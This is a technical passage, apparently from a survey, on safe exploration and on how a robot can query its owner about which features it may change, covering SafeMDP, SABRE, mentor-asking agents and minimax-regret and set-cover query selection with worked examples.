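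In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2 instead of using the theorem's value, which makes the rover very conservative. By their formula, the interval then extends about 1.4 standard deviations either way, so a single step could have up to an 8% chance of exceeding the 25-degree limit even if the model is right. The five-degree margin probably offset much of this risk. The team also had to tune the model to get both safety and good coverage.

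SafeMDP only maps the safe region. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added a reward that the agent must also discover. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region and then looks for the best policy inside it. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and, after a bounded number of steps, its policy is close to the best safe one.

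Mapping the whole safe region wastes time if the reward lies near where the agent starts. Wachi and Sui therefore have the agent assume that rewards are as high as plausible in unexplored places and as low as plausible in places it knows to be safe. If the best plan under these assumptions stays in the known region, the agent stops exploring. On a smaller Mars map, SNO-MDP earned 49% of the reward available to an agent that knew everything in advance, and 78% with early stopping. A variant of the stopping rule without the same proof reached 81%. SafeMDP earned 34%. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

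### No instrument measures permission

A rover can measure a slope, but a household robot has no sensor that measures whether the owner minds it driving onto the carpet. The owner may come home hours later, or may be annoyed and say nothing. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes one old remote branch as a cautious trial and nobody complains that afternoon, it has learned very little, because the colleague who needed the branch may be on holiday. The rover can also treat a 20-degree slope as a warning that steeper ground may be near, but a household robot gets no warning even a centimetre from a forbidden carpet.

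Human prohibitions also need not vary smoothly. Suppose box b1 is fragile and b2, half a metre away, is not. Even if an instrument could read +1 for a permitted push and −1 for a forbidden one, the signal would fall by 2 in half a metre, so $L$ would be at least 4 per metre. A reading of +1 at b2 would then certify pushes within at most 25 centimetres, so the robot would have to push b1 to find out whether doing so is forbidden. Turchetta and colleagues say that staying safe without prior knowledge is impossible if, for example, the signal is discontinuous.

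The return requirement doesn't suit household limits either. A robot that cannot clean carpets cannot undo crossing one, so SafeMDP would never let it cross, even if the owner didn't mind. For the same reason, SafeMDP would never let an agent permanently delete a file.

Smoothness is a problem even for physical quantities. Gaussian-process methods usually need a number describing how smooth the signal is, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive this number from the knowledge they normally have. In numerical experiments, a wrong value led to significant violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the number from data instead, but an underestimate can still lead to unsafe experiments, and an overestimate can stop exploration early.

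### Replacing the sensor with a person

If only the owner knows what is allowed, the agent can ask her about an action before trying it. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) takes this approach with an algorithm called SABRE. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that must not roll off the stairs, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's possessions. Between cleaning runs, the robot can ask a safety oracle, such as the owner, a yes-or-no question about whether a given action is safe in a given situation. It can ask only about situations it has already encountered, since it could not describe any others, but it can ask about actions it hasn't tried.

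Yes-or-no answers carry less information than measurements. If a signal changes linearly and the agent has several readings, it can estimate where the signal crosses the threshold. If it knows only that one group of points is safe and another is not, the boundary could be anywhere between them.

SABRE therefore starts from a set of candidate safety rules and discards each rule that contradicts an answer. The region of disagreement is the set of situations where the remaining rules differ about some action. The robot follows only policies that every remaining rule allows, so it is safe whichever of them is true. Among these policies, it looks for one likely to take it into the region of disagreement, where it collects situations to ask about. After each batch of answers, the region shrinks and more policies become available.

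Suppose the owner's rule is that the robot may push any box lighter than some unknown weight. If the robot knows that 2 kilograms is allowed and 10 is not, asking about 6 halves the remaining range. But if any combination of 20 boxes might be fragile, there are about a million candidate rules, and learning about one box tells the robot nothing about the other 19, so it has to ask about every box it wants to push. SABRE doesn't need a smooth signal, but it saves questions only if the owner's prohibitions follow a pattern that somebody has included in the set of candidates.

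Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot has zero probability of taking an unsafe action, even while learning, and a high probability of ending with a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best safe one. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, whereas the number of practice runs grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. These results require that the true rule is among the candidates, that the answers are always right, and that the robot knows one policy that is always safe, such as not moving. They also require technical limits on how complicated the rules and the environment can be. If the true rule is missing from the candidates, the safety guarantee no longer holds, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation.

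In a small simulated test with 7000 runs, the robot asked about roughly 0.2% of the situation-action pairs it met, took no unsafe actions and earned about the same reward as an algorithm that ignored safety. A program answered the robot's questions, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work with a real owner.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement for perfect answers in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a policy from noisy yes-or-no judgements and prove that, with high probability, every policy they run during training meets the constraints, including the slightly altered versions they run to see which changes help. They add a term to the objective that falls without limit as the policy approaches a constraint, and they keep each update too small to cross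 it. Training has to start from a policy that already meets every constraint with some room to spare.

This takes a great many judgements. Halving the allowed gap between the final policy and the best one raises the bound on the number of judgements at least 128-fold. The constraints also apply to averages over many responses, so, like other expected-cost limits, they can allow rare but serious violations.

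In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask less of the person, who watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. Their system warns whenever the robot gets close to a state where the person stopped it before. They calibrate "close" so that the system misses at most a chosen fraction of unsafe runs on average, and a couple of dozen stopped runs are enough. However, the robot must first behave unsafely while someone watches, and the guarantee covers only the policy the person watched, in similar conditions.

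### Asking a mentor when something looks unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent learns whether an action was safe. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent never observes this probability. The agent aims to get through all $T$ steps nearly as safely as the mentor would, while asking on a share of steps that shrinks as $T$ grows.

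Their first result is that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 short sections, and in each section one of two actions is right, independently of the others. The harm from a wrong action varies smoothly, so a mistake in a section this short carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. But over a million steps, an agent that asked a mentor only 1,000 questions would guess wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout would be about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knew the right action in each section would be perfectly safe. The agent faces the same problem as with the fragile box, and smoothness alone doesn't solve it.

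The positive result needs two assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that don't match the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn at random according to the weights. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

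With these assumptions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to MDPs with irreversible steps, where the agent must also earn reward. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two unexplored actions, one of which leads to heaven for ever and the other to hell. The agent cannot find out which is which by trying one without risking hell for ever, but a mentor can tell it.

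The agent becomes self-sufficient slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers. The table applies the growth rates in the two papers to a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions, 2024 paper | Questions, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

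The algorithm in the 2025 paper asks fewer questions, but risk falls slightly more slowly as a result. The paper says that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggests that starting with a set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions. The demonstrations in the previous section would be a natural source of this data.

The agent must also reliably tell when a situation is unfamiliar, which remains an open problem. The 2025 paper discusses a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would treat them as dissimilar. This reasoning holds when the limit depends on something visible. If the owner cares about pale carpets, a robot that compares floors by colour and texture can generalise sensibly from room to room. But two boxes that look identical are equally familiar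 to the robot whatever is inside them, so if its mentor has just pushed one, it will push the other without asking.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor that can either follow its usual policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe, while acting can cause unlimited harm. The paper proves that an agent that always acts at the first opportunity, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss, and that no algorithm can learn when acting is worthwhile if every situation is very unfamiliar. When situations are not all so unfamiliar, the paper's cautious algorithm has an average loss per step that goes to zero. It acts only in fairly familiar situations and stops where the results have been bad.

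This agent observes the reward after it acts, so it can learn from harm that affects the reward. But a robot that crosses a forbidden carpet reaches the switch sooner and gets a higher reward than usual, so it would keep crossing.

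## Which question should the agent ask when it already has a safe plan?

A robot that cannot learn its limits by trial has to ask its owner, who will not want to answer a question about every object in the building. In their 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask her once, before it sets off, about at most $k$ features, and she says which of them it may change. The robot already has a safe plan, the ten-minute detour in the switch example, and the query is meant to find a quicker plan that she permits.

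An agent can easily interrupt its owner with a question that doesn't help. On the slides for the paper, Zhang and colleagues show a robot asking "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" In the building with the switch, both routes past a box also go through door d2, so the robot would have to take the detour even if the owner said yes to both boxes.

### Features that could never matter

The building has seven unknown features: the carpet, three boxes and three doors. No combination of limits would give the robot a reason to move b3, open d3 or close d1, so asking about those three would be pointless.

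Zhang and colleagues make this precise with dominating policies. A dominating policy is the best policy for some possible division of the unknown features into free and locked:

$$\Gamma = \left\{ \arg\max_{\pi:\, \Phi(\pi) \cap \Phi = \emptyset} V^{\pi} \;:\; \Phi \subseteq \Phi_? \right\}$$

Here $\Phi_?$ is the set of unknown features, $\Phi$ is the subset that the owner might have locked, and $\Phi(\pi)$ is, as before, the set of unknown features that policy $\pi$ changes. Every policy considered leaves the features known to be locked unchanged. A relevant feature is an unknown feature that at least one dominating policy would change.

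The direct way to find $\Gamma$ is to solve a planning problem for each of the $2^7$, or 128, sets of features that the owner might have locked. The algorithm DomPolicies avoids most of this work by building its list of relevant features as it goes. It first finds the best route with nothing locked and lists the unknown features that this route changes. It then locks combinations of the listed features, smallest first, finds the best route under each, and adds any new features to the list. It stops when it has dealt with every combination of listed features. Each planning problem is the linear programme behind the strict rule, with only the chosen combination locked.

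In the switch example, DomPolicies solves five planning problems:

| Features locked | Best route | Value | Unknown features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | −2 | carpet |
| carpet | Past box b1 | −5 | b1, d2 |
| carpet, b1 | Past box b2 | −6 | b2, d2 |
| carpet, d2 | Long detour | −10 | none |
| carpet, b1, b2 | Around the boxes | −8 | d2 |

The features b3, d3 and d1 never get onto the list. The four features on the list have 16 combinations, and DomPolicies skips 11 of them. It skips a combination when it has already found the best route with some of those features locked, and that route doesn't touch the others either. Seven of the 11 lock other features but not the carpet, so the best route is still across the carpet. With only b1 locked, for instance, the robot can still take that route because it doesn't touch b1. The other four lock the carpet along with features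 that a route already found doesn't touch. For example, when b1 is locked as well as the carpet and d2, the best route is still the detour.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds every dominating policy. For any locked set, the algorithm has found the best policy when only the features in that set that are on the final list are locked. That policy doesn't change any of the set's other features, because any feature it changed would be on the list. So it respects the whole set, and since it is the best policy under fewer restrictions, it is also the best under all of them.

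In the worst case, DomPolicies must solve one problem for every combination of relevant features, so each additional relevant feature can double the work. Regan and Boutilier (2010) found a similar difficulty with unknown rewards in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, where they counted the policies that would be best under some reward function the user might have. In randomly generated problems, the average count rose only from about 3 to 11 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. But with 64 states, increasing the unknown reward from 2 dimensions to 8 raised the average from 2 to about 6,100, and the search took more than 22 hours. For a robot asking about limits, the number of things that could be in the way is therefore probably more of a problem than the size of the building.

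### Regret of a question

Once the robot has four relevant features and may ask about only one or two, it needs a way to compare questions. Let $\Phi_q$ be the features it asks about and $\Phi_c$ the features the owner would in fact let it change. After her answer, it may use only the features that are in both sets, so the value of its best plan is

$$u(\Phi_q, \Phi_c) = \max_{\pi:\, \Phi(\pi) \subseteq \Phi_q \cap \Phi_c} V^{\pi}$$

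A "no" leaves the robot with the plan it had, so this value never falls below −10 in the example.

Regret is the value lost by making one choice when another would have done better. The pairwise maximum regret, a measure that Zhang and colleagues adapt from Regan and Boutilier, is the most the robot could lose by asking $\Phi_q$ instead of a particular rival question $\Phi_{q'}$:

$$\mathrm{PMR}(\Phi_q, \Phi_{q'}) = \max_{\Phi_c} \big( u(\Phi_{q'}, \Phi_c) - u(\Phi_q, \Phi_c) \big)$$

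The maximum regret of a question, $\mathrm{MR}(\Phi_q)$, is its largest pairwise maximum regret against any rival of the same size. The minimax-regret query is the question whose maximum regret is smallest. In effect, the robot assumes that an opponent will see its question and then pick both the owner's limits and the rival question to make the robot's regret as large as possible.

Suppose $k = 1$ and the robot asks about the carpet. The opponent does best by locking the carpet and making d2 free. The robot then takes the detour for −10, but it could have gone around the boxes for −8 if it had asked about d2, so the maximum regret is 2. If the robot asks about d2 instead, the opponent locks d2 and makes the carpet free. The robot then gets −10 when it could have gotten −2 by asking about the carpet, so the maximum regret is 8.

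| Question | Worst case for it | Rival's value | Robot's value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | only d2 is free | −8 | −10 | 2 |
| d2 | only the carpet is free | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| b1 or b2 | only the carpet is free | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| carpet and d2 | only b1 and d2 are free | −5 | −8 | 3 |
| carpet and b1 | only b1 and d2 are free | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| b1 and d2 | only the carpet is free | −2 | −10 | 8 |

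If the robot may ask about one feature, it should ask about the carpet, and if it may ask about two, it should ask about the carpet and d2. Allowing a second feature raises the smallest maximum regret from 2 to 3, even though more information cannot hurt the robot, because the competing questions can then also cover two features, which is enough to open the route past b1. Maximum regret compares a question with others about the same number of features, not with what the robot could do if it knew all the owner's limits.

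Suppose the robot asks about the carpet and d2, and hears that it may open the door but not cross the carpet. It can now go around the boxes for −8. If the owner will tolerate a second interruption, it can repeat the calculation. Asking about b1 has a maximum regret of 2, because b2 might have been the free one, and asking about b2 has a maximum regret of 3, so it should ask about b1.

### Avoiding most of the comparisons

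The definition calls for a search over every rival question and every set of limits the owner might have. Zhang and colleagues shorten this in several ways. The opponent gains nothing by freeing a feature that the rival question didn't cover, since this can only help the robot. It is therefore enough to go through the dominating policies that change at most $k$ unknown features, and suppose each time that the owner allows exactly the changes that policy needs:

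$$\mathrm{MR}(\Phi_q) = \max_{\substack{\pi' \in \Gamma \\ |\Phi(\pi')| \le k}} \Big( V^{\pi'} - \max_{\pi:\, \Phi(\pi) \subseteq \Phi_q \cap \Phi(\pi')} V^{\pi} \Big)$$

The policy $\pi'$ that gives the maximum is the adversarial policy for the question. In the table, the adversarial policy for "carpet and d2" is the route past b1.

Two theorems reduce the number of questions the robot has to score. The first applies to a set of at least $k$ features. If the adversarial policy for every $k$-feature question drawn from the set changes only features in the set, then the best question drawn from the set is also the best question overall, and the robot can ignore the remaining features. The MMRQ-k algorithm builds such a set by starting with one question and adding the features that question's adversarial policy changes. It then scores the new questions this makes possible and repeats the process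 until the set stops growing.

With $k = 2$, suppose the algorithm starts with the carpet and d2. The adversarial policy goes past b1, so b1 joins the set. The algorithm then scores the other two pairs, "carpet and b1" and "b1 and d2". Their adversarial policies change nothing outside the set, so it stops. It has scored three of the six possible pairs, none of which includes b2.

The second theorem, query dominance, lets the algorithm discard a question without scoring it. Suppose it has scored question A and found A's adversarial policy. If A covers every feature of that policy that question B covers, then B does at least as badly as A against that policy, so B's maximum regret is at least A's. For example, "carpet and b2" covers neither b1 nor d2, while "carpet and d2" covers one of them, so the robot can tell that "carpet and b2" has a maximum regret of 3 or more.

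How much the theorems help depends on the layout. Suppose there are $n$ carpets, each on a different route, and the robot prefers the first route to the second, the second to the third, and so on. For $k = 2$, MMRQ-k then has to consider only three carpets, however large $n$ is. But Zhang and colleagues also give a layout in which it has to consider every pair of carpets.

### A bad question is safe

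DomPolicies plans routes across carpets that the owner may well have locked, but the robot uses these plans only to choose a question. After the answer, it plans again under the strict rule, and if the question was useless, it takes the detour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "quick and dirty" versions of their method can never harm an agent that starts with a safe plan, though they are less likely to help it.

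This separation is the method's most practical feature, because exact calculation won't be possible in a large world. The robot can stop DomPolicies early, leave out policies that need more permissions than it can ask for, or guess the adversarial policy, all without becoming less safe. In the reward problem, Regan and Boutilier found that a small subset of their policies gave very close approximations to minimax regret. The final planning step can't be approximated in this way, because a mistake there can send the robot across a locked carpet. The guarantee also assumes that the owner's answer is correct.

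### The test on random carpets

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-k on a 6-by-6 grid in which the robot starts at the bottom left and has to turn off a switch at the top right, moving up, right or diagonally. They placed ten carpets at random, each one a separate unknown feature. Entering a cell with a carpet costs nothing, and entering any other cell costs a random amount between 0 and 1, so the robot generally prefers carpets. The left column and the top row never have carpets, which guarantees a safe path. They ran 1,500 trials and scored each question by its normalised maximum regret:

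$$\frac{\mathrm{MR}(\Phi_q) - \mathrm{MR}(\Phi_{\text{best}})}{\mathrm{MR}(\Phi_{\text{empty}}) - \mathrm{MR}(\Phi_{\text{best}})}$$

The best possible question scores 0, and one that covers only irrelevant or already settled features scores 1. In the switch example with $k = 2$, the question "carpet and b1" would score 0.4.

The main competing method was the Chain of Adversaries, a greedy heuristic. It starts with an empty question, finds the policy that an opponent would most like to use against that question, adds the features that this policy changes, and repeats until the question is full. This works in the switch example, where it picks the carpet and then d2, but Zhang and colleagues give a small case in which it fails. A route across carpets c1 and c2 has a penalty of 0, a route across c1 alone has a penalty of 1, a route across c3 has a penalty of 10, and avoiding all the carpets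 has a penalty of 20. If the robot may ask about two carpets, the heuristic picks c1 and c2 because they are on the best route. The owner may have locked c1 and left c3 free, in which case the robot avoids all the carpets and its penalty is 10 higher than necessary. Asking about c1 and c3 risks a penalty only 1 higher than necessary, because c2 matters only if c1 is free, and then it reduces the penalty by only 1.

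Viappiani and Boutilier knew of this weakness in the heuristic, which comes from their work on recommending products. Their 2020 paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, describes a case with five products in which the heuristic starts with the safest single product and adds one more. A customer who has to choose from the resulting pair faces a worst-case loss of 0.45, compared with 0.07 for the best pair.

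On the grid, MMRQ-k always found the minimax-regret question. Exhaustive search did too, but it quickly became too slow as $k$ increased. The Chain of Adversaries often found the best question when $k$ was small, but fell behind as $k$ grew. When $k$ was close to the number of carpets, all the methods did well because there were few possible questions. The Chain of Adversaries fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four features and all ten were relevant, which allows 210 different questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) add in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a short account of the same work, that the Chain of Adversaries is faster than MMRQ-k.

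MMRQ-k's score of zero is unsurprising, because the method minimises the quantity being scored. The more informative result is that a method that needs less computation seems to be good enough most of the time, except when the robot has many relevant features and may ask about a moderate number of them.

### Doors that the robot closes again

The owner might hold a third view of a door, that the robot may open it as long as the robot closes it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call such a feature revertible, meaning it may change freely during the task but must be back at its initial value by the end. The robot can now ask two questions about d2, whether it is locked and whether it may stay open.

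In the experiments, this extension increased the difference between the methods. The Chain of Adversaries used both its questions on d2, to get permission to go through the door and leave it open. MMRQ-k asked whether d2 was locked and whether the carpet was locked. MMRQ-k's choice makes sense because closing a door takes one extra step. In the switch example, if closing d2 takes a minute, a robot that may open the door but must close it gets −9 by going around the boxes. Permission to leave the door open would add one point, while permission to cross the carpet would add seven.

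Revertible features can't express every concern about doors. An owner worried about the cat won't mind a door that was open for two seconds but may mind one that was open for the whole errand, and both count as reverted. More refined permissions are possible, but DomPolicies then has to consider every relevant combination of values, and there can be as many of these as there are states. Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying cautiously, for example by always closing the door even if the owner would sometimes let it stay open.

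### What the method takes for granted

The method treats the features as independent, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. But real prohibitions come in groups. An owner who has packed all the boxes herself probably has the same view of each, so the robot should ask about only one. Zhang and colleagues mention this shortcut for guaranteed correlations. If the correlation is only likely, the strict rule still requires separate permission for each box, and the robot can't use the first answer to decide about the others.

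The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly how its actions change the world. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) studies agents that are unaware of their own side effects. In its example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. A robot whose model left out the dirt would list the box as relevant and the rug as irrelevant. It would ask about the box, get a truthful "yes", and dirty the rug with the owner's apparent consent. In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that the method also assumes nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

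### Why the worst case and not the average?

Planning for the worst outcome would not help the robot choose a question, because the worst answer to any question is "no" to everything. That answer leaves the robot with the detour at −10, so every question would tie. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret for much the same reason, since it indicates how much the result could improve with more information.

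The main alternative is to ask the question that gives the best plan on average, which requires a probability for each limit. Viappiani and Boutilier say that minimax regret is suitable when such probabilities are hard to obtain. A robot new to a building is in that position. But if the robot does have probabilities, ignoring them can lead it to ask a worse question. Suppose, as before, that the owner has locked the carpet with probability 0.30, b1 with probability 0.04 and d2 with probability 0.01. Asking about the carpet and d2 then gives an average value of −3.8, and asking about b1 and d2 gives −5.2, so the same question is best both on average and in the worst case. If the probability that the carpet is locked is 0.9, however, the first question averages −7.4 and the second still averages −5.2. A robot using minimax regret would still ask the first question, because the maximum regret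 of the second is as high as that of asking nothing, even though the second would usually save five minutes.

The problem is clearer if the robot is strong enough to knock a hole in the wall and reach the switch in one minute, and nobody has told it that the wall is locked. With $k = 1$, asking about the wall has a maximum regret of 8, because the carpet might have been free. Asking about the carpet has a maximum regret of 9, because the wall might have been free. So the robot uses its one question to ask whether it may knock a hole in the wall. This is safe, but it is a poor question, and a robot that assigned any sensible probability to the wall being locked would not have asked it.

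Zhang and colleagues tested their questions on a simulated owner who considers each unknown feature free with the same probability $p$. For intermediate values of $p$, MMRQ-k also did better on average than the Chain of Adversaries. When $p$ was very low, no question helped much, and when it was close to 1, the Chain of Adversaries caught up. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison was with another method that ignores probabilities, and in the cases above, the average and the worst case favor different questions because some features are much more likely to be locked than others.

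A robot could also ask whatever would reduce its uncertainty most. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has an agent choose the feedback that is most informative about the penalties for its side effects, and discusses measuring this by how much the agent's beliefs change. On a single errand, this kind of rule could pick the wrong feature. If the robot is evenly split on whether b3 is locked and fairly sure about everything else, asking about b3 is most informative, but the answer would not change its route. Viappiani and Boutilier say that choosing questions by the value of the resulting decision often produces better questions than choosing them to reduce uncertainty.

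But knowing about b3 might be useful on a later errand. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of what the person values does. If the owner has told the robot about the carpet and d2, the robot can reuse those answers on its next errand. But if that errand takes it past b3, its small regret on the way to the switch does not show how well it will do. The paper also notes that the usual regret-based approach sets no advance limit on how many questions are needed to reduce regret to a given level.

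## What should the agent ask when no plan is known to be safe?

Choosing a question by minimax regret requires the robot to have a safe plan to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that knows of no safe plan. It asks the owner about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

The robot could always find out whether a safe plan exists by asking about every unknown feature, so the aim is to find out with the fewest questions on average. Zhang and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that the robot knows the probability that each unknown feature is free.

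Their smallest example has four unknown features and two routes. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. These routes are the only dominating policies (policies that are best for some combination of limits), so feature 4 is irrelevant. Features 1, 2 and 3 are free to change with probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6.

One natural strategy is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about its features, starting with the one most likely to be free. Both routes have a 30% chance of being safe, so the robot can start with feature 2. If the owner says yes, it asks about feature 1 and then stops, because a "yes" makes the route safe and a "no" blocks both routes. If she says no to feature 2, it asks about feature 3, and then about feature 1 if feature 3 is free. This takes 2.24 questions on average (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.6).

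The robot does better by asking about feature 1 first. Half the time the owner says no and the robot can stop. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and asks about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked. The average is 1 + 0.5 × 1.4, or 1.7 questions, and no other order has a lower one.

### Two covering problems

It is easy to say when the robot has proved that no safe policy exists: every dominating policy must need at least one locked feature. Let $S_{rel}$ be the list of relevant features for each dominating policy, which in the example is {1,2} and {1,3}, and let $\Phi^A_L$ be the features the robot knows are locked. Then no safe policy exists once

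$$\Phi^A_L \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } \Phi \in S_{rel}$$

This is a set-cover problem in which the locked features must cover every route. Locking feature 1 covers them all, and so does locking both 2 and 3.

A safe policy exists once all the features on one route are free. But this condition considers one route at a time, so it gives little guidance on which feature to ask about when several routes overlap. Zhang and colleagues therefore restate it using an idea from linear programming. When a linear programme has no solution, engineers look for small groups of conflicting constraints and drop one from each group. The robot can't drop a constraint, but it can ask the owner whether the constraint really exists.

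An irreducible infeasible set, or IIS, is a set of unknown features with two properties. If the owner has locked all of them and nothing else, no safe policy exists. And if any one of them turns out to be free, a safe policy does exist. In the example the IISs are {1} and {2,3}. If $S_{IIS}$ is the list of IISs and $\Phi^A_F$ is the set of features the robot knows are free, a safe policy exists once

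$$\Phi^A_F \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } \Phi \in S_{IIS}$$

After each answer, the robot updates its list of IISs and its list of routes. When the owner frees a feature, the robot removes every IIS that contains it and deletes it from the routes, since the feature can no longer block them. When she locks a feature, the robot removes every route that needs it and deletes it from the IISs. The robot can stop as soon as either list is empty.

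The switch building works the same way if the robot can neither take the long detour nor walk around the boxes. Each route then needs either the carpet, or box b1 and door d2, or box b2 and door d2. The IISs are {carpet, d2} and {carpet, b1, b2}. The carpet is in both IISs, so the robot can go if the answer to the carpet is "yes". A "no" leaves {d2} and {b1, b2}, so the robot needs permission for the door and one of the boxes.

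### An error in the printed formula

To compute the IISs, the 2020 paper takes the sets that share exactly one feature with every dominating policy:

$$S_{IIS} = \{\Phi \subseteq \Phi_{rel} : |\Phi \cap \Phi'| = 1 \text{ for every } \Phi' \in S_{rel}\}$$

This formula gives the right answer in the paper's example and in the building, but it is not correct in general. Suppose there are three routes, which change {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}. Only {b} and {a,c} contain exactly one feature from each of the first two routes. {b} contains no feature from the third route and {a,c} contains two, so the formula yields no sets. The algorithm treats an empty list as a sign that a safe policy exists, so the robot would stop before asking anything, although it needs two permissions. The robot would not break a limit, but the linear programme that is supposed to return the policy would have no solution.

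The paper's definition of an IIS is sound, but it implies a weaker condition than the formula does. An IIS must share at least one feature with every route, and each of its features must be the only one it shares with some route. The IISs are therefore the minimal hitting sets of $S_{rel}$. For the three routes above, these are {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}, because locking any two of the three features blocks every route.

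The printed formula works exactly when the underlying Boolean formula is read-once, which means that it can be written with each variable appearing once. Golumbic and Gurvich, in *Read-once functions*, show that minimal hitting sets meet every minimal combination in exactly one element if and only if this condition holds. The example with features 1, 2 and 3 is read-once because it can be written as "1 and (2 or 3)". The three routes with a, b and c are not read-once, and neither are routes that change {a,b}, {b,c} and {c,d}. In the last case, the printed formula finds {a,c} and {b,d} but misses {b,c}. A robot that asked about a and d first, and got two yeses, would conclude that it had a safe route, although every route still needs b or c.

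Nested routes cause the same problem even when the formula is read-once. Suppose the quickest route crosses carpets a and b, one slower route crosses only a, and another crosses only b. All three can be dominating policies, but no set contains exactly one feature from each of {a}, {b} and {a,b}. This layout must be fairly common on a grid with many carpets.

Every set the printed formula finds is a genuine IIS, so its only mistakes are omissions. An omission can make the robot report a safe policy too early, but cannot make it give up too early. Using minimal hitting sets instead fixes this, but takes more computation. Golumbic and Gurvich report that the best algorithm then known for the conversion was quasi-polynomial, slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. The robot can also avoid relying on the list by solving the linear programme after each answer to check whether a safe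 policy exists yet. An incomplete list then leads to some extra questions at worst.

### Choosing the next question

A complete plan for asking is a tree with a branch for every possible answer, and the number of such trees grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. Zhang and colleagues instead score each feature, ask about the best-scoring one, update both lists and rescore the rest.

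Their first score, the set-cover heuristic, is the share of each covering problem that the robot expects one question to finish:

$$h_{SC}(\varphi) = p_F(\varphi)\,\frac{n_{IIS}(\varphi)}{|S_{IIS}|} + p_L(\varphi)\,\frac{n_{rel}(\varphi)}{|S_{rel}|}$$

Here $p_F$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities that feature $\varphi$ is free or locked, $n_{IIS}$ is the number of remaining IISs that contain it, and $n_{rel}$ is the number of remaining routes that need it. In the first example, feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and features 2 and 3 each score 0.5, so the robot asks about feature 1 first, which is the best choice.

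Suppose, as before, that the owner has locked the carpet in the building with probability 0.30, b1 with 0.04, b2 with 0.02 and d2 with 0.01. The carpet scores 0.80 and nothing else scores much above 0.50, so the robot asks about the carpet first. It needs 1.6 questions on average. If the probability that the carpet is locked is 0.90 instead, its score falls to 0.40 and the robot starts with the door. It then needs about 2.0 questions on average, compared with 2.8 if it started with the carpet.

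The robot would then usually end up with permission for d2 and b2 and take a route worth −6, without finding out whether it could have taken a better one. Zhang and colleagues don't consider the values of policies at this stage and list doing so as future work. For now, once the robot has a safe policy, it can switch to the minimax-regret method to ask for a better one.

Both covering problems are adaptive submodular: the expected progress from asking about a given feature never increases as more answers come in, because the number of remaining IISs and routes that contain the feature can only fall. Golovin and Krause showed in 2011 that for problems of this kind it is nearly optimal to ask whatever makes the most expected progress. A robot could therefore concentrate on the IISs if it knew that a safe policy existed, or on the routes if it knew that none did. A real robot doesn't know which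 is true, so the set-cover heuristic is a compromise between the two.

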